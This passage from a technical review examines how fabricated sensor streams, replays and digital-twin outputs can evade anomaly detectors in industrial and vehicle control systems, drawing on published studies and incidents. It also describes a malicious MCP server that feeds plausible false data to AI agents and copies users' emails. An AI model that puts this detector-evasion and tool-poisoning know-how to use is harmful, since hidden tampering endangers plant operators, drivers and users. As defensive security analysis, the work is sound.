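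By the same arithmetic, a twin fitted to a year of readings could supply false data for years before a typical error in one coefficient became obvious, but errors in the form of the model or changes in the equipment would probably matter sooner.

### Making the system harder to learn

Khojasteh and colleagues suggest adding a *privacy-enhancing signal* to the control input to make learning harder for the attacker. This signal differs from a watermark, which works only if the attacker cannot observe it. In their model, the attacker can read every control input, so a twin would reproduce the effects of a watermark along with those of ordinary commands.

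In simulations, they added random signals with 9 or 16 times the variance of the disturbances. For a recording of a given length, the attacker's success rate fell as the signal became stronger. However, they warn that strong noise can speed up the attacker's learning, because the system's response to a large input reveals more about its coefficients. For the correlation test, an added signal makes the attacker's error smaller but any remaining error easier to detect. These effects roughly cancel if the signal stays at the same strength throughout.

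The class of signals that Khojasteh and colleagues analyse mathematically instead reduces the predictable part of each reading, so the recording contains less information about a. This lowers the upper limit on the probability of deception, but not necessarily the probability itself. The proof also requires that the operator's commands contain no information about a beyond what is in the readings. This condition may be hard to meet, because engineers normally tune a controller to the system it controls. The example that Khojasteh and colleagues give also worsens control performance.

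### Accuracy relative to the operator's model

The analysis assumes that the operator knows a exactly. Khojasteh and colleagues justify this by noting that the operator has had much longer to study the system, but they call it more realistic to assume that neither side knows the true value. If neither does, the a in the residual formula is the operator's estimate, and a false stream has to match that estimate, which may differ from the tank's actual coefficient.

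An operator may use a digital twin to predict a tank's sensor readings and raise an alarm when the incoming readings differ from the predictions. If an attacker generates false readings with a copy of the same twin, the predictions and the false readings use the same coefficient, so the error term is zero. The false readings will pass the test no matter how poorly the twin describes the tank.

When a twin is out of date, genuine readings can look more suspicious than false ones. Suppose the tank's insulation improves and its coefficient rises from 0.90 to 0.91, while the twin still uses 0.90. With a constant heater setting of 2, the real tank settles around 22.2 degrees and its residuals are 0.22 too high on average. The outdated twin's readings stay around 20 degrees, with no shift in their residuals. A detector that relied on the twin would eventually raise an alarm on the real tank and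 accept the simulated one.

### Learning from recorded data alone

The equation for the tank is known except for one coefficient. Industrial equipment and vehicles have many interacting variables, but researchers have used neural networks to imitate their sensor readings without writing out the equations.

In *A Deep Learning-based Framework for Conducting Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2017) reported that false sensor readings could bypass detectors even when the attacker had no access to the detectors' workings. The attacker intercepts sensor readings or commands for a period. The researchers tested this on data from a laboratory gas pipeline and a water treatment system. They were challenging the view that such attacks were unlikely because they required detailed knowledge of the target.

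The pipeline data contained 68,803 observations taken two seconds apart, covering about 38 hours of operation. Feng and colleagues used four-fifths of the record for learning and the rest for the attack. They aimed to report pressures 4 or 8 units below the true value, which normally ranged from 0 to 40. The data came from a recorded log, so the controller could not respond to the false readings, and the pressure in the pipeline could not change as a result.

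*Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes an attacker who does not know how the physical system behaves but knows how its sensors relate to its state. The attacker also knows the settings of the estimator, the program that combines predictions with readings. In several case studies, neural networks produced large errors in the estimated state without triggering the detector. The attack still requires internal information that an operator would normally keep private.

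Two studies from 2026 remove that requirement. In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, ud din, Ghayour Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) trained a generator only on recordings of normal operation. They tested it on a simulated electric vehicle changing lanes at 20 kilometres per hour. The generator replaced one signal, the vehicle's sideways distance from the centre of the lane. The vehicle moved as much as 2.51 metres off course and spent 3.37 seconds outside a corridor extending 0.9 metres to either side.

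The study explains how a large error can produce only small residuals. In the tank, 10 per cent of any temperature difference disappears at each step, so an error that raises every residual by 0.1 levels off at 1 degree. A vehicle's sideways position does not tend to return to its earlier value in this way. If the corresponding coefficient is 1, meaning that all of the error carries over to the next step, the same increase in the residuals allows the error to grow by 0.1 at every step, reaching 100 after 1,000 steps.

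The researchers also ran a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which real communications equipment exchanged messages with a simulated truck. While the truck was under cruise control, the false readings made its speed deviate by 7.7 kilometres per hour. The residual exceeded the alarm threshold on 0.43 per cent of readings. The generator also produced plausible readings from recordings of a real heavy vehicle, but that test did not include a vehicle responding to the generated readings.

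The attack evaded two of the five intrusion detectors much more successfully than the other three, so the claim that it evaded all five needs qualification. The researchers set each detector to a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The two that monitored only the altered signal flagged 0.1 per cent of the attacked readings. The other three also monitored other signals and flagged between 23 and 28 per cent. These three still missed most of the attacked readings, but an operator who received alarms on about a quarter of the data would have good reason to investigate. The researchers conclude that defenders should check whether different signals are consistent with one another.

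### From recordings to risk ratings

A companion study, *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026), reports lower alarm rates. It uses the same simulated electric vehicle but fits a simpler, linear model to the recordings. The attacker learns from two driving manoeuvres and attacks during a third. The model estimates the normal range of prediction errors from the recordings alone, to within 1 per cent of the range for the vehicle's own estimator.

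The study compares this attacker with one who has full knowledge of the vehicle's model and estimator. The two attacks have almost the same effect, and five learned detectors raise alarms at similar rates for both. Replay makes the vehicle depart much farther from the lane but triggers far more alarms.

| Attack | Largest departure | Time outside the lane | Alarm rates of the five learned detectors | Feasibility rating |
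|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from recordings | About 1.25 m | 9.2 s | 1.6–2.4% | High (8 points) |
| Full knowledge | 1.25 m | 9.2 s | 1.5–2.2% | Low (21 points) |
| Replay | 23.2 m | 6.4 s | 65–79% | High (8 points) |

The feasibility ratings follow ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. Each rating is based on the total points for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack requires, so a lower total means an easier attack. If an attacker doesn't need confidential design data, or the extra time and expertise that go with it, the total falls by 13 points and the feasibility rating rises from Low to High.

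The standard then combines feasibility with the severity of the harm, but it does not account for whether a detector would notice the attack. The learned attack and replay both receive the maximum risk value of 5. To account for detection, ud din and Ahmed propose reducing this value according to the share of attacked readings that the best detector flags. Their formula, which is not part of the standard, gives 4.91 for the learned attack and 1.83 for replay. The share of flagged readings is an imperfect measure of protection because an operator may need only a few alarms to respond.

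The alarm rates also depend on how the researchers define success. They set the detectors to a false alarm rate of 1 per cent but count an attack as stealthy if the alarm rate stays at or below 3 per cent. The attack lasts 9.6 seconds at 1,000 readings per second, so a rate of 2.4 per cent means about 230 alarms, compared with 96 at the 1 per cent rate. Alarms often come in clusters, so the extra alarms are weaker evidence of an attack than the same number of independent alarms, but an operator could still test for the increase.

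### Conditions behind the vehicle results

Both 2026 studies assume that the attacker can read messages on the vehicle's internal network and overwrite selected ones, because the network does not authenticate them. They also assume that the attacker has secretly made long, clean recordings of normal operation. A shorter recording would generally leave larger errors in the learned model, and a recording that contained faults could train it on the wrong behaviour.

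Operating conditions during the attack must also match those in the recordings. The companion study uses a new manoeuvre but keeps the same simulated vehicle, speed and noise sources. A heavier load or worn tyres could change how a real vehicle responds to steering. If the operator's model accounted for this and the attacker's did not, the difference would appear in the residuals, as an error in â would.

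Ud din, Ghayour Bhatti and Ahmed show only that their attack evades tests of the residual's size. In their lane-change simulation, the residual test flags 0.7 per cent of attacked readings, compared with 0.9 per cent of normal ones. The residuals' average squared size, adjusted for the expected noise, falls from 3.01 to 2.21 under attack, although the researchers describe the residuals as indistinguishable from normal operation. Each of the three sensors normally contributes about 1 to that figure, so the fall is consistent with a false signal that lacks most of the usual sensor noise.

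A test for residuals that are too small could detect this. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, the drop in their size reaches three standard errors after about 84 readings, which take less than a tenth of a second in this simulation.

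## How simulated readings get into a data stream

The vehicle attacks overwrote messages on an internal network, but false data can also enter at other points. With the heated water tank, someone could warm the probe, alter its messages, edit the historian's records or take control of the twin. The point of entry determines which programs receive the false values. If someone alters only the historian's records, the controller still responds to the tank's real temperature, but a model trained on those records learns from false temperatures.

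| Point of entry | Access required | Models exposed | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor's surroundings | Physical or radio proximity | All that use the sensor | Recorded incidents |
| Messages in transit | A position on the network | Those that receive the altered messages | Laboratory tests |
| Controller, gateway or historian | Ability to run code or edit records | Those supplied by that device or database | Recorded incident |
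| Crowd-sourced service | User accounts, phones or a transmitter | Maps and tracking services | Recorded incident and demonstrations |
| Digital twin | Control of the twin or its incoming data | Those that use the twin's output | Simulations |
| Accidental mixing | None | Live models and later training runs | Recorded incident |

### The sensor's surroundings

A person can change the conditions around a sensor without access to a computer. For example, if someone heats the air around a temperature sensor, the sensor can still measure that air accurately. Strictly speaking, the reading is not fabricated, and a digital signature proving which device sent it would still be valid.

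A suspected case of sensor tampering occurred at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris in April 2026. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April, temperature readings from the national forecasting office's weather station jumped by about 4 and 5 degrees, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Each jump set the day's highest recorded temperature, which determined the outcome of bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report winnings of $14,000 on the first day and $20,000 on the second.

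Traders and weather enthusiasts noticed the jumps and alerted the forecasting office, Météo-France. Its technicians examined the data and inspected the station, and the office then filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. One meteorologist suspected a heating device near the sensor, but as of late April nobody had confirmed the cause.

The readings from 15 April show why observers were suspicious. The temperature peaked at 18.8 degrees and fell to 16.9, then rose to 21.9 in 12 minutes while humidity dropped sharply. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, adds that no neighbouring station recorded a similar change.

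The comparison with other stations is stronger evidence of local heating than a comparison between instruments at the same station, because a heater would produce temperature and humidity readings that agreed with each other. Warming air from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees without adding moisture reduces its relative humidity by about 27 per cent.

The jumps also mattered because the bets depended on the day's maximum temperature. An error of 5 degrees lasting 12 minutes adds only about 0.04 degrees to a day's average, but it can set the day's maximum. An automatic insurance payment triggered by a single high temperature would have the same weakness.

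False radio signals can deceive satellite-navigation receivers. *Ships fooled in GPS spoofing attack suggest Russian cyberweapon* (David Hambling, 2017) describes a ship near the Black Sea port of Novorossiysk whose receiver placed it at an airport more than 30 kilometres away. The captain contacted nearby ships and found that the tracking system showed at least 20 vessels at the same airport. These signals and the Paris temperatures did not need to match normal behaviour to have an effect.

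Researchers have also demonstrated this route with cameras. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats to AI systems that interact with physical equipment, describes tests in which digital billboards briefly displayed realistic road signs or pedestrians. Driver-assistance systems reacted to hazards that did not exist, although nobody had tampered with the vehicles.

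### Messages in transit

To alter a reading in transit, an attacker must be on the network between the sender and the recipient, and the recipient must accept the altered message as authentic. *A Digital Twin Framework for Cyber Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) covers deleting, inserting, modifying and replaying messages. Deleting a command can stop a machine from reacting, and replaying one can make it repeat an earlier state.

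The paper argues that all four attacks on the physical equipment can be stopped if the twin's state matches the equipment's and the equipment has enough data and time to respond to the twin. This is too optimistic if the twin learns about the equipment from the altered messages, because it will then match the false readings.

A second, unaltered copy of the data can expose altered readings. Suppose a fault holds the tank 4 degrees above its target, and the controller responds by cutting the heating by 2 degrees per step. If an attacker alters only the readings sent to the historian, the historian may store temperatures near the target alongside unusually low heater commands. Residuals calculated from the stored data would then be 2 degrees too high on average. To hide this, the attacker would also have to change the recorded commands.

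Attackers may also target the link between a plant and its twin. In *Intrusion Detection System in Digital Twins for Industrial Control Systems*, Zamanian and Kihl consider a factory that exchanges data with a twin in the cloud. They assume that the factory network is isolated and that the twin runs in a trusted environment, so the connection between them is the weak point. Their attacker can read, change and replay messages in both directions, so the twin may receive data describing a state the factory was never in.

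Zamanian and Kihl propose modelling the factory and the twin as finite state machines, which specify the permitted states and changes between them. A monitor would look for deviations from these rules. It could catch a machine that appeared to go from "off" to "finished" without running, but it could miss a replay of a normal production cycle, which would contain only permitted changes. Their paper describes planned work and reports no experiments.

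The hardware-in-the-loop test with the simulated truck provides firmer evidence for this route.

### Controllers, gateways and stored records

An attacker who can run code on a controller or gateway can replace readings before passing them on. Encrypting the connection to the historian does not prevent this, because the values are already false before they are encrypted.

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, is the best-known case. *A Testing Based Approach for Security Analysis of Smart Semiconductor Systems* (Dodge, Pedrielli and Jevtić, 2023) describes how it took control of the centrifuges while making the equipment appear normal to operators, and cites an estimate that it ruined about a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. The paper dates the attack to 2012, but security researchers had identified the malware in 2010.

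Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) explains that one version of the Stuxnet malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop during the attack. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, found the malware not through the sensor data but while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting.

To change records in a historian, an attacker needs permission to edit them or a way to bypass the access controls. The attacker can make the change after the event, when the later readings and commands are already available. Real-time alarms can't catch it because they have already processed the original values. Comparing the records with a backup or the controller's own log could reveal the change.

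AI agents add another kind of gateway. Hatami and colleagues discuss the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets language models get data and use software tools through separate servers. If an agent gets a plant's temperatures this way, a malicious server can return a plausible series instead of the real one. The agent may not have a direct connection to the sensors that would let it check the readings.

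Hatami and colleagues report a malicious server of this type that secretly copied users' emails to an attacker. The incident shows that a compromised server can reach real users, but it did not involve fabricated sensor readings. The survey also describes how false sensor streams could reach agents through such servers, but this is a threat analysis with no documented incident of that exact kind.

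The survey also explains that a check that works in an investigation may be too slow for a control system. One method looks for traces that small variations in mains frequency leave in audio and video recordings. It needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, while a protective relay in a power grid may work on a 4-millisecond cycle, so the relay could complete several thousand cycles before the check finishes.

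### Invented devices in crowd-sourced services

Many map and tracking services combine reports from devices they do not own. An attacker may be able to send these services false reports using only ordinary user accounts, a collection of phones or a radio transmitter, without access to the services' computers.

Ships broadcast their identity, position and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and tracking websites collect these broadcasts from receivers around the world. The basic system does not authenticate its messages. *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified Near Russian Black Sea Naval Base* (H. I. Sutton, 2021) describes false AIS tracks that showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching Sevastopol in June 2021, while live webcams showed both ships still in port in Odesa.

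These tracks placed real ships in the wrong location, but false reports can also create traffic where there is none. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps displayed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. He revealed the cause himself in a video. The phones and their movements were real, but Google Maps processed their data as slow-moving vehicles.

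Software can imitate phones, so physical ones aren't needed. Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, showed that simulated devices could appear as drivers on the navigation service Waze. A "Sybil" device is one of many false identities controlled by one person. The researchers proposed having nearby devices confirm one another's presence, which would make it harder to pass off a group of simulated devices as real traffic.

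False identities weaken checks that rely on agreement between devices. When ten phones report slow traffic, their agreement is useful evidence if they are independent, but it adds almost nothing if one program controls them all. A routing model that counts each device separately would treat both cases the same way.

### A compromised twin

An attacker who controls a twin can change its output without touching the original sensors. *Security Attacks and Solutions for Digital Twins* (2022) warns that malicious code could alter a twin's simulation settings, and that an attacker might control both the physical system and the twin. Removing the attacker from one would then leave the other compromised.

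Dodge and colleagues simulated an attack through a twin that manages photolithography, the stage of chip production that prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The twin assigns batches of wafers and the patterned masks they require to different machines. The attacker makes the twin falsely report that a machine's queue is full or that a mask is unavailable. These false reports concern equipment status rather than temperatures, but the factory acts on them as it does on other data from the twin.

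The researchers used a search algorithm to find patterns of false reports that would slow production while causing few alarms. The alarms came from a chart that tracked how long each batch took. The researchers kept this chart outside the twin because an attacker who controls a twin used to detect anomalies also controls the detector.

In a model with 10 machines and 45 masks, the attacks added about 3,500 seconds, or roughly 6 per cent, to the average production time per batch. On average, 8.3 per cent of batches fell outside the chart's limits, compared with the researchers' target of 5 per cent. In a smaller model, false reports about queues caused delays similar to those caused by false reports about masks, but set off fewer alarms.

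Dodge and colleagues describe the attack as more than 90 per cent undetectable, but this figure refers to individual batches. An operator who counted alarms over time would have a much better chance of noticing the attack than one who judged each batch separately. If 5 per cent of normal batches fall outside the limits and batches are independent, the increase to 8.3 per cent reaches three standard errors after about 390 batches. The researchers expect the attack to be discovered eventually, but point out that the attacker may already have caused costly delays by then.

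No digital twin supplied the false readings in any of the documented incidents described here. Stuxnet used a recording, and the Paris case probably involved a physical heat source. Hatami and colleagues' list of real-world incidents includes a video deepfake that led staff to transfer $25 million, but no fabricated stream of numerical sensor readings. Elsewhere, their survey mentions manipulated inputs that caused medical devices to malfunction, but gives no place, date or type of device.

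This is weak evidence about how often such attacks occur, because a survey can miss incidents and companies may not publish them. Investigators might also have no reason to suspect a false stream that succeeds. For now, the case that twin-generated deception is a threat is based on theory and experiments.

### A twin that is out of step

Attackers can also mislead a twin by delaying or blocking its incoming data, even if every reading it receives is genuine. Suppose the readings from the heated tank reach its twin ten steps late, but the twin treats them as current. With a constant heater setting, the variance of the difference between the tank's live readings and the twin's predictions rises from 1 to 6.55. The alarm rule with a threshold of 3 then goes off on about 24 per cent of genuine readings.

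An operator might raise the threshold to 7.7 to restore the original false alarm rate. But the rule would then miss the first reading of a sudden 5-degree error about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for a properly synchronised twin at the original threshold. A delay could therefore make a later fabrication easier to hide, even if the attacker did nothing to improve the false readings.

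In *Digital Twin Degradation* (2026), Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas tested whether delayed input prevents a digital twin from detecting attacks. They trained a neural network on normal operation to serve as the twin. A detector compared the twin's predictions with the actual readings and accumulated evidence over time. They then delayed the twin's input by ten steps without retraining the detector.

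| Dataset | Attacks detected: normal / delayed | False alarm rate: normal / delayed | Average steps to detection: normal / delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, a water treatment testbed | 35 of 35 / 35 of 35 | 1.38% / 1.65% | 22 / 26 |
| HAI, an industrial control testbed | 48 of 50 / 49 of 50 | 0.48% / 1.67% | 28 / 44 |
| BATADAL, a simulated water network | 2 of 5 / 4 of 5 | 0.50% / 1.67% | 10 / 12 |

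The detector still found most attacks, although it took longer on all three datasets. Kampourakis and colleagues suggest that an out-of-step twin may even make some attacks more visible. The BATADAL results offer little support for this, because the false alarm rate more than tripled and the researchers counted an attack as detected if at least one alarm occurred during it. More frequent alarms will coincide with more attacks by chance, and the dataset's five attacks are too few to distinguish this effect from a real improvement.

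Their method doesn't determine whether a discrepancy comes from a delay, an attack or both. It also assumes the attacker can't change the twin's model. The researchers acknowledge that detection becomes much harder if an attacker controls both the twin and the physical process.

A twin's design can also prevent it from matching the real plant. *Synchronization in Digital Twins for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) explains that a twin that receives only a plant's inputs cannot track unexpected faults. The twin that reported normal temperatures after the tank's heater burned out had this problem.

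### Simulated values stored by accident

Simulated data can enter a live system without an attacker. An engineer may leave a test running, or a simulated value used to fill a gap in the sensor data may lose the label that marks it as simulated. Login controls will not prevent these mistakes, because the people who make them have legitimate access.

On 9 November 1979, long before digital twins, data simulating a Soviet missile attack entered the live warning system of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and concluded that the warning was false. NORAD later moved testing with simulated data to a separate facility. The US General Accounting Office investigated the system's failures in *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981).

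If a tank's temperature probe sends no readings for ten steps, the tank's twin can fill the gap with the most likely temperatures. Each filled value follows the tank's equation exactly, so all ten residuals are zero. When the real readings return, the first residual has a variance of about 4.7 instead of 1 and crosses the alarm threshold of 3 about 17 per cent of the time. A detector that checks only for large residuals would therefore accept all the simulated readings but might raise an alarm on the first real one.

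Adding realistic random disturbances to the filled values would remove the suspicious run of zeros, but the simulated temperature would then drift independently of the real one, and the variance of the first genuine residual would rise to about 8.5. That reading would trigger the alarm about 30 per cent of the time. If an engineer deleted it as an error, the historian would be missing a real temperature while still containing the ten simulated ones.

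## Why a trained model accepts false readings

A simple alarm rule accepted all ten of the simulated temperatures that filled a gap in the tank's record. A machine-learning model trained on years of the tank's data might seem harder to deceive, but a short argument suggests otherwise:

1. A trained model receives only numbers.
2. Training teaches it which numbers are usual.
3. A fabricated stream can consist of usual numbers.
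4. The model therefore has no ground for rejecting that stream.

The first premise is true of all the learned detectors described below. Timestamps and status codes make little difference, because whatever produces the false readings can usually supply those too. The choice of sensors matters far more. If the model also receives readings from a probe that an attacker cannot reach, it may be able to use them to reject the false ones.

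The third premise is easy to satisfy for a while. A recording of normal operation contains only readings that were once genuine, and an accurate twin can produce realistic new ones. Either can become unusual if conditions change or when the stream switches between real and false readings.

The second premise is the weakest. Many detectors learn too loose a standard for which streams are usual, so they also accept some that no real plant would produce.

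### What a low score means

A prediction-based detector forecasts the next reading from earlier ones and scores the difference between the forecast and the actual reading. The alarm rule for the tank's residual is a simple example. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied a larger detector for SWaT, the water treatment testbed. Its recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, uses the last 12 seconds of data from 51 sensors and actuators to predict the next second. The detector adds up the differences between predictions and readings over time and raises an alarm if the total for any sensor passes a limit.

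The network forecasts from the same stream that the detector is checking. Once a false stream has run for 12 seconds, the network's entire input is false. From then on, the score measures only whether each false reading fits the ones before it.

A reconstruction-based detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. It typically has to compress the input into fewer numbers first, so it reproduces data well only if they follow the patterns in its training set. The score is the average squared error across the n readings:

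score = (1/n) × the sum of (reading − reconstruction)²

The simplest autoencoder for a tank with two probes would compress the two readings into their average and return it for both. If the probes read 20.8 and 20.6, it returns 20.7 for each. Each error is 0.1, so the score is 0.01. This autoencoder has learned only that the probes agree. An autoencoder trained on dozens of sensors can learn many such relationships and each sensor's usual range.

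Erba, Taormina and colleagues tested a detector of this kind in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019). Its designers had set the threshold so that 99.5 per cent of the training data fell below it, which required no examples of false data. A threshold chosen this way controls how often genuine data raise an alarm, but it does not show how often false data will.

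A low score therefore means that the readings resemble the training data in the respects the detector checks, not that a probe measured them. Suppose 1 per cent of the hours in a historian are fabricated and 99 per cent of the genuine hours have low scores. If 99 per cent of the fabricated hours also have low scores, then 1 per cent of low-scoring hours are fabricated, and the operator has learned nothing from the score. If only 5 per cent of the fabricated hours had low scores, the proportion would fall to about 0.05 per cent.

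### Adversarial perturbations and unfamiliar data

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, calculated to exploit an error in a particular model and make it give the wrong answer. A fabricated stream that resembles normal data does not depend on such an error, because the model correctly detects the resemblance.

Jia and colleagues studied perturbations by an attacker who fully knew the neural network, including its parameters. They changed sensor values by 1 or 10 per cent on SWaT and on WADI, a water distribution testbed in Singapore. The detectors' accuracy fell by about 50 per cent on average. This figure overstates how well the perturbations hid attacks, because the researchers also tried to make normal data look anomalous, and many of the detectors' errors were false alarms.

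SWaT also has 23 fixed rules about its equipment. For example, if the water level in the first tank is 500 millimetres or lower, the inlet valve must be open 12 seconds later. These rules easily caught perturbations aimed only at the neural network, so the researchers also had to adjust the reported states of valves and pumps. A complete replay of normal operation would satisfy the rules without adjustment, because the plant met them during the recording.

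Developers can try to correct the model's errors by adding perturbed examples, labelled as attacks, to the training set, but Jia and colleagues found that this rarely helped unless the perturbations were large. Adding replayed examples would put the same readings in the training set twice, once labelled normal and once labelled false. No model could learn to separate them from their values alone, although a program that kept the original recording could search for exact repeats.

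Researchers call an input *out-of-distribution* if it is unlike the model's training data. Such an input can be genuine. After the tank's heater burns out, the real temperatures fall to levels that may never have appeared in the training data, while a twin that still simulates a working heater produces temperatures similar to those in the data.

| Input | Did a probe measure it? | Does it resemble the training data? | Likely score |
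|---|---|---|---|
| Normal temperatures | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Real temperatures after the heater fails | Yes | No | High |
| The same temperatures with an adversarial perturbation | Only in part | No | Low, because of an error in the model |
| Temperatures from a twin with a working heater | No | Yes | Low |

Published work does not always distinguish these cases. Patterson, Parmar and colleagues (2022), in *A White-Box Adversarial Attack Against a Digital Twin*, added random noise to three of the 15 data channels in a vehicle's twin. The anomaly score rose from 5.79 to 9.72, and the detector's classification changed from normal to anomalous. The paper concludes that an adversary can pass off a true anomaly as normal, but its experiment shows the reverse. Calculating the noise also required no knowledge of the model. The detector correctly flagged the altered data as unusual.

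### Hiding attacks on two water networks

Erba and colleagues tested whether false readings could hide a physical attack from the autoencoder. Their attacker interferes with a water network and alters the readings that the controllers send to the supervisory system, where the autoencoder runs.

The study used two datasets. The first, from a new version of the simulated BATADAL network, has 43 variables recorded every 15 minutes and covers a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. The second, from WADI, has readings from 82 sensors taken every second and covers 14 days of normal operation and 15 attacks over two days.

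The researchers compared three ways of hiding the attacks. The first replayed every sensor's normal readings from the same time on an earlier day. The second used full knowledge of the detector to search for values it would accept. The third had no access to the detector and passed the readings through a neural network trained only on recordings of normal operation. The table shows the detector's *recall*, the share of readings during attacks that it flagged.

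| Method of hiding the attack | Recall, simulated network | Recall, real testbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay of every sensor | 0 | 0.07 |
| Search with full knowledge of the detector | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Network trained on normal recordings | 0.14 | 0.31 |

The replay used no information about the detector, yet it did better than the search on the simulated data and equally well on the real data. This is strong evidence that the detector's weakness went beyond errors that a knowledgeable attacker could find. The network trained on normal recordings also lowered the recall of two detectors with different architectures, which suggests that all three had learned similar patterns.

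On the real testbed, however, the detector flagged 7 per cent of the replayed readings, compared with about 1 per cent of normal ones. An operator who tracked the alarm rate might have noticed the increase during a long attack.

The researchers also ran the detector live on the testbed while they repeated five of the physical attacks. It detected four when the readings were unaltered, and none when either the search or the trained network altered them to hide the effects. The researchers simulated the attacker's access to the data, so the trial did not test whether an intruder could gain that access.

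On the simulated network, replaying only some of the sensors generally caused more alarms than leaving the attack unhidden, because the false readings no longer matched the genuine ones around them. This held until the replay covered 40 of the 43 variables. On the real testbed, replaying as few as three well-chosen sensors lowered the detector's recall. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95 per cent of the readings, but only the results from the simulated network support this.

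### Detectors that accept a flat line

A detector that had learned how a plant works should reject readings that the plant could not produce. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested this on four detectors from leading security conferences, none of them a deep neural network of the kind in the 2019 study. To hide recorded attacks, they replaced the real readings with one of three crude substitutes: a replay of earlier readings, a constant value equal to the sensor's average, or random noise with the sensor's usual average and spread. A human operator would easily spot the constant value, which appears as a flat line on a chart.

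| What the detector checks | Recall, original attacks | Replay | Constant value | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor's pattern over time | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Rules linking sensors and actuators | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.49 |
| Predictions for one sensor | 0.28 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Three sensors together, at two times | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three of the four detectors accepted the flat line, for different reasons. The pattern detector measures how far recent readings are from the centre of past patterns, and a constant average lies near that centre. The rule-based detector applies many of its rules only when something happens, such as a valve opening, and a flat line contains no events. The prediction-based detector forecasts a value close to the average, so a reading at the average produces only a small error.

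The heated tank is an extreme example. With the heater at 2 degrees per step, a constant reading of 20 produces a residual of exactly zero every time. The chance of ten genuine residuals in a row all falling within 0.05 of zero is about one in 100 trillion. Yet an alarm rule that responds only to large residuals gives this stream the best possible score. These detectors had learned only some limits that typical streams stay within, not which streams are typical.

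Two of the detectors that accepted the flat line were better at catching the random noise. The prediction-based detector caught some of the noise because the values jumped too far from one reading to the next. It missed nearly all of the noise once the researchers reduced the spread of the values, even though the readings still had no realistic pattern over time. The rule-based detector flagged the noise because the random valve and pump states broke its rules. When the researchers changed those states to avoid breaking the rules, the detector's recall fell to 0.05.

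The fourth detector compares three sensors' values with their values 100 time steps later. To find out why it resisted the flat line and the noise, Erba and Tippenhauer removed parts of its input and retrained it. Without the later values, it accepted a constant set to each sensor's median. With only one sensor, it accepted all the substitutes. Its resistance therefore came from combining sensors and times. It did not need examples of attacks, because it remained resistant when they trained it on normal data alone.

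The comparison warrants caution because the researchers had to rebuild two of the detectors from their published descriptions and could not reproduce the rule-based detector's original results on the real testbeds. The most resistant detector also had the easiest task, because its data came from a simulator and covered only three sensors.

In a later study of vehicles (ud din and Ahmed, 2026), learned detectors missed nearly all the false readings generated by a model fitted to recordings, but flagged most of the replayed ones. Replay is thus a less reliable way to fool a detector than the water studies suggest. Water use follows a daily cycle, so yesterday's readings can pass for today's, but a recording of one driving manoeuvre fits a different manoeuvre poorly.

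### When the input is an image

Some controllers use a neural network to estimate a vehicle's position from camera images. Researchers studying attacks on such networks often add small perturbations to the images. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, argue that an attacker who controls the camera's data has no reason to keep the changes small. The attacker could instead supply an ordinary picture of the road as seen from another position.

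If a false camera image shows the road from half a metre to the left of the car's true position, a good network will estimate that the car is half a metre to the left, because that is the correct interpretation of the image. The controller then keeps this false position near the centre of the lane while the real car drifts away from the centre. The attacker must also falsify the other sensors in the same way.

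The tank's equation shows why this can leave almost no evidence. Let s[k] be the difference between the true state and the reported one, so each reading is x[k] − s[k]. If the difference follows the system's own equation without disturbances or control inputs, then s[k+1] = a·s[k], and the operator's residual is

(x[k+1] − s[k+1]) − (a·(x[k] − s[k]) + u[k]) = w[k]

This is the same residual that genuine data would produce. Only the first false reading contains any evidence, because the difference has to start from a nonzero value.

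The physical system determines whether the difference becomes dangerous. In the tank, any difference fades, but if a were 1.1, a difference of 0.001 would exceed 1 after 73 steps. Khazraei and colleagues therefore concentrate on systems that move away from their target without constant correction, such as a rod balanced upright. A car is a borderline case. At 25 metres per second, an undetected heading error of 0.001 radians moves it sideways by 2.5 centimetres every second.

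In simulated attacks, false images and sensor readings made a balanced rod move into an unsafe position and a car leave its lane. Across 1,000 simulated drives, two standard detectors with false alarm rates of 5 per cent raised alarms no more often during the attack than before it.

Their analysis also shows that a better controller can make the attack harder to detect. The false position starts slightly away from where the car would normally be, and a controller that quickly corrects deviations removes this discrepancy sooner.

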